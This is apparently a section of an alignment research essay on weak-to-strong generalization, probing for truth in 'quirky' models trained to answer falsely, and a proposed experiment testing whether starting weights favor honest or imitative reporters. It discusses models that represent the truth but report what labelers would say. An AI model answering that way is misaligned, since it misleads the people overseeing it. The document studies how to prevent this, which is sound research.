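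Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out mathematically how the starting point affects learning in a two-layer network. Their student's neurons start out pointing into a small region of the input space that contains the feature the task needs, but training must still find the feature's exact direction. The number of examples needed to find it grows as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in the region. If the region has 100 dimensions and the full space has 10,000, this gives about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without knowledge of the region, any method would need about 10,000.

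The student also keeps the other features it learned in pretraining, as long as their groups of neurons are large enough. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student can lose features that resemble the one it is learning. Both findings are encouraging for designed starts, but the theory assumes the supervisor is nearly right. The guarantee gets no better than the supervisor's error, so it doesn't cover a supervisor with serious systematic mistakes.

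A student doesn't strictly need a pretrained start to do better than its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes this effect in a student with random initial weights. A good start isn't always enough, either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) treats the problem as combining a biased starting model with biased labels. In that framework, training the model briefly on the labels does not generally lead to the right answers, however much data there is, because it produces a compromise between two sources that are wrong in different ways.

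The problem is far from solved. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods on a model with about 4 billion weights, supervised by one with about 0.5 billion. They recovered 23% of the gap, and Anthropic used that result as a baseline for AI systems working on the same problem.

### Models that represent the truth and answer otherwise

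A starting point can favor honesty only if the model represents the truth in a form that it could learn to report. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by training models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model had to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 such models, using eight language models and 12 tasks.

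They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, using only Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts, the probes mostly still gave the true answer, even though the model gave Bob's answer. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, and 75% when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The probes worked best in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones.

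So training a model to give false answers doesn't necessarily remove the truth from its internal signals. But these models still needed the truth to answer Alice's prompts, and most of the training changed only a small add-on to the weights. A model that only ever imitated its labelers might keep less of the truth. Bob's mistakes may also be a poor stand-in for deception. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* distinguishes behavior that a model represents as deceptive from an arbitrary link between questions and false statements. Bob's rule for addition could easily be an arbitrary link of this kind.

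Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how ordinary training changes the way models turn their representations into answers. In all six pretrained models, probes could almost perfectly separate true statements from false ones, both with and without a negation. Several of those models still answered poorly, and post-training (the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) corrected this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, even though probes could still separate the two kinds of text.

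Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to call human messages AI-written and AI messages human. A probe trained on the original model's internal signals for news texts also swapped the two labels on chat messages.

The model had therefore learned from correct labels a rule that failed on a different kind of text, and the failure was already visible in the starting weights. This suggests checking a proposed starting point before fine-tuning by training a probe on the easy questions and testing it on the other kinds, which takes little compute. The check still needs some reliable answers for those other kinds. The evidence for it also comes from one training study, on a task where the labels contained no human errors to imitate.

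No published experiment seems to have varied a network's starting weights, kept the later training the same, and measured whether the network became honest or imitative. Several studies come close. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining data, but measured whether models chose misaligned actions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicted the student's improvement across 12 pairs, but it measured improvement in accuracy rather than honesty. Mallen and colleagues used questions that can distinguish honest from imitative answers, but used them to test probes.

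### Would smaller starting weights help?

Smaller initial weights often favor simple or sparse solutions, so they would help only if honesty is the simple solution, which it isn't in Christiano's example. Imitation may also be sparser, because the reporter needs only information about what the camera will show, while an honest answer may depend on many of the predictor's internal signals. Shrinking all the initial weights could then make imitation more likely.

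Relative scale looks more promising. Suppose a reporter uses the difference-of-squares model from the theory section, with one input for the truth and one for the answer a person would give. The second signal is stronger, as it might well be in a model trained on human text, so an easy question with the answer yes has the input (1, 1.5) and the target 2. The designer makes the starting weights on the truth twice as large as those on the human answer. Training on this one example gives:

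| Starting weights (truth, human answer) | Learned coefficients | Output when the truth is yes and a person would say no |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | (1.28, 0.48) | 0.56 (honest) |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | (0.21, 1.19) | −1.58 (imitative) |

As in the earlier example with unequal starting weights, the ratio matters only while the weights are fairly large. A designer who wants to use relative scale would therefore have to avoid the very small weights that helped in many of the composition experiments.

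This is also much harder in a real network, where nobody can point to one weight for the truth and another for the human answer. Probes could help find the relevant signals. But Mallen and colleagues' probes needed correct labels, and a signal that tracks the truth on easy questions might instead track what people believe. The designer would then face a smaller version of the original problem.

### An experiment that would test the idea

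A small simulation would avoid many of these difficulties, because the experimenter would know the truth in every scene. It could be a simple version of the guarded diamond, with rooms on a grid, objects that move, and a camera that screens can block. A network would first learn to predict the camera image from the starting layout and the actions. A short program would stand in for the human labeler and answer questions using only the camera image.

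The experimenter would then prepare three starting points by training copies of the network to answer questions about a set of practice rooms:

- In the honest start, the labels give the true answer even when the camera is misleading.
- In the imitative start, the labels give the labeler's answer.
- In the neutral start, the questions cover only scenes where the two answers agree.

All three would get the same amount of practice, then the same final training on 100,000 questions about new rooms with different objects, where the camera is always right. The test would use scenes from these new rooms where the camera is wrong. A further version could replace the ordinary practice training with meta-learning.

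The experimenter would test Christiano's second argument by replacing 10, 100 or 1,000 of the final questions with ones where the camera is wrong and the label matches the camera. Three starts and four levels of error (including none), with 50 seeds for each combination, would require 600 small networks. Each seed should change the order of the data as well as the random initial weights. The main result would be the share of networks in each group that answer honestly, measured when they first fit the data and again after a hundred times as many steps.

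If the starting point acts as a prior, the honest start should produce more honest networks than the neutral one when there are no errors, and it should take more errors to turn them into imitators. The number of errors needed would measure the start's practical strength. A design that fails after ten errors in 100,000 would be useless with human labelers, but one that withstands 1,000 could be valuable. If the groups differ at first but converge with longer training, the start has only delayed imitation. If the honest start does no better than the neutral one even without errors, honesty learned in one set of rooms didn't carry over to another.

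The same networks could test the Alignment Research Center's counterexample. After the final training, the experimenter would add rooms with different physical rules, so that the predictor has to learn a new way of making predictions. The experimenter would then train the reporter on easy questions about the new rooms. If a reporter stays honest in the old rooms but imitates the labeler in the new ones, it has become the mixed reporter that the counterexample describes. Repeating the experiment with the new rules added gradually would show whether that prevents this.

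The 12 language-model tasks from Mallen and colleagues already include both true answers and answers with systematic errors. Researchers could use 11 of the tasks to prepare honest, imitative and neutral starting points, then fine-tune each on questions from the twelfth where the two sets of answers agree. Repeating this with each task held out in turn would show whether a starting point that favors honesty on the mistakes used to prepare it also favors honesty on a new kind of mistake.
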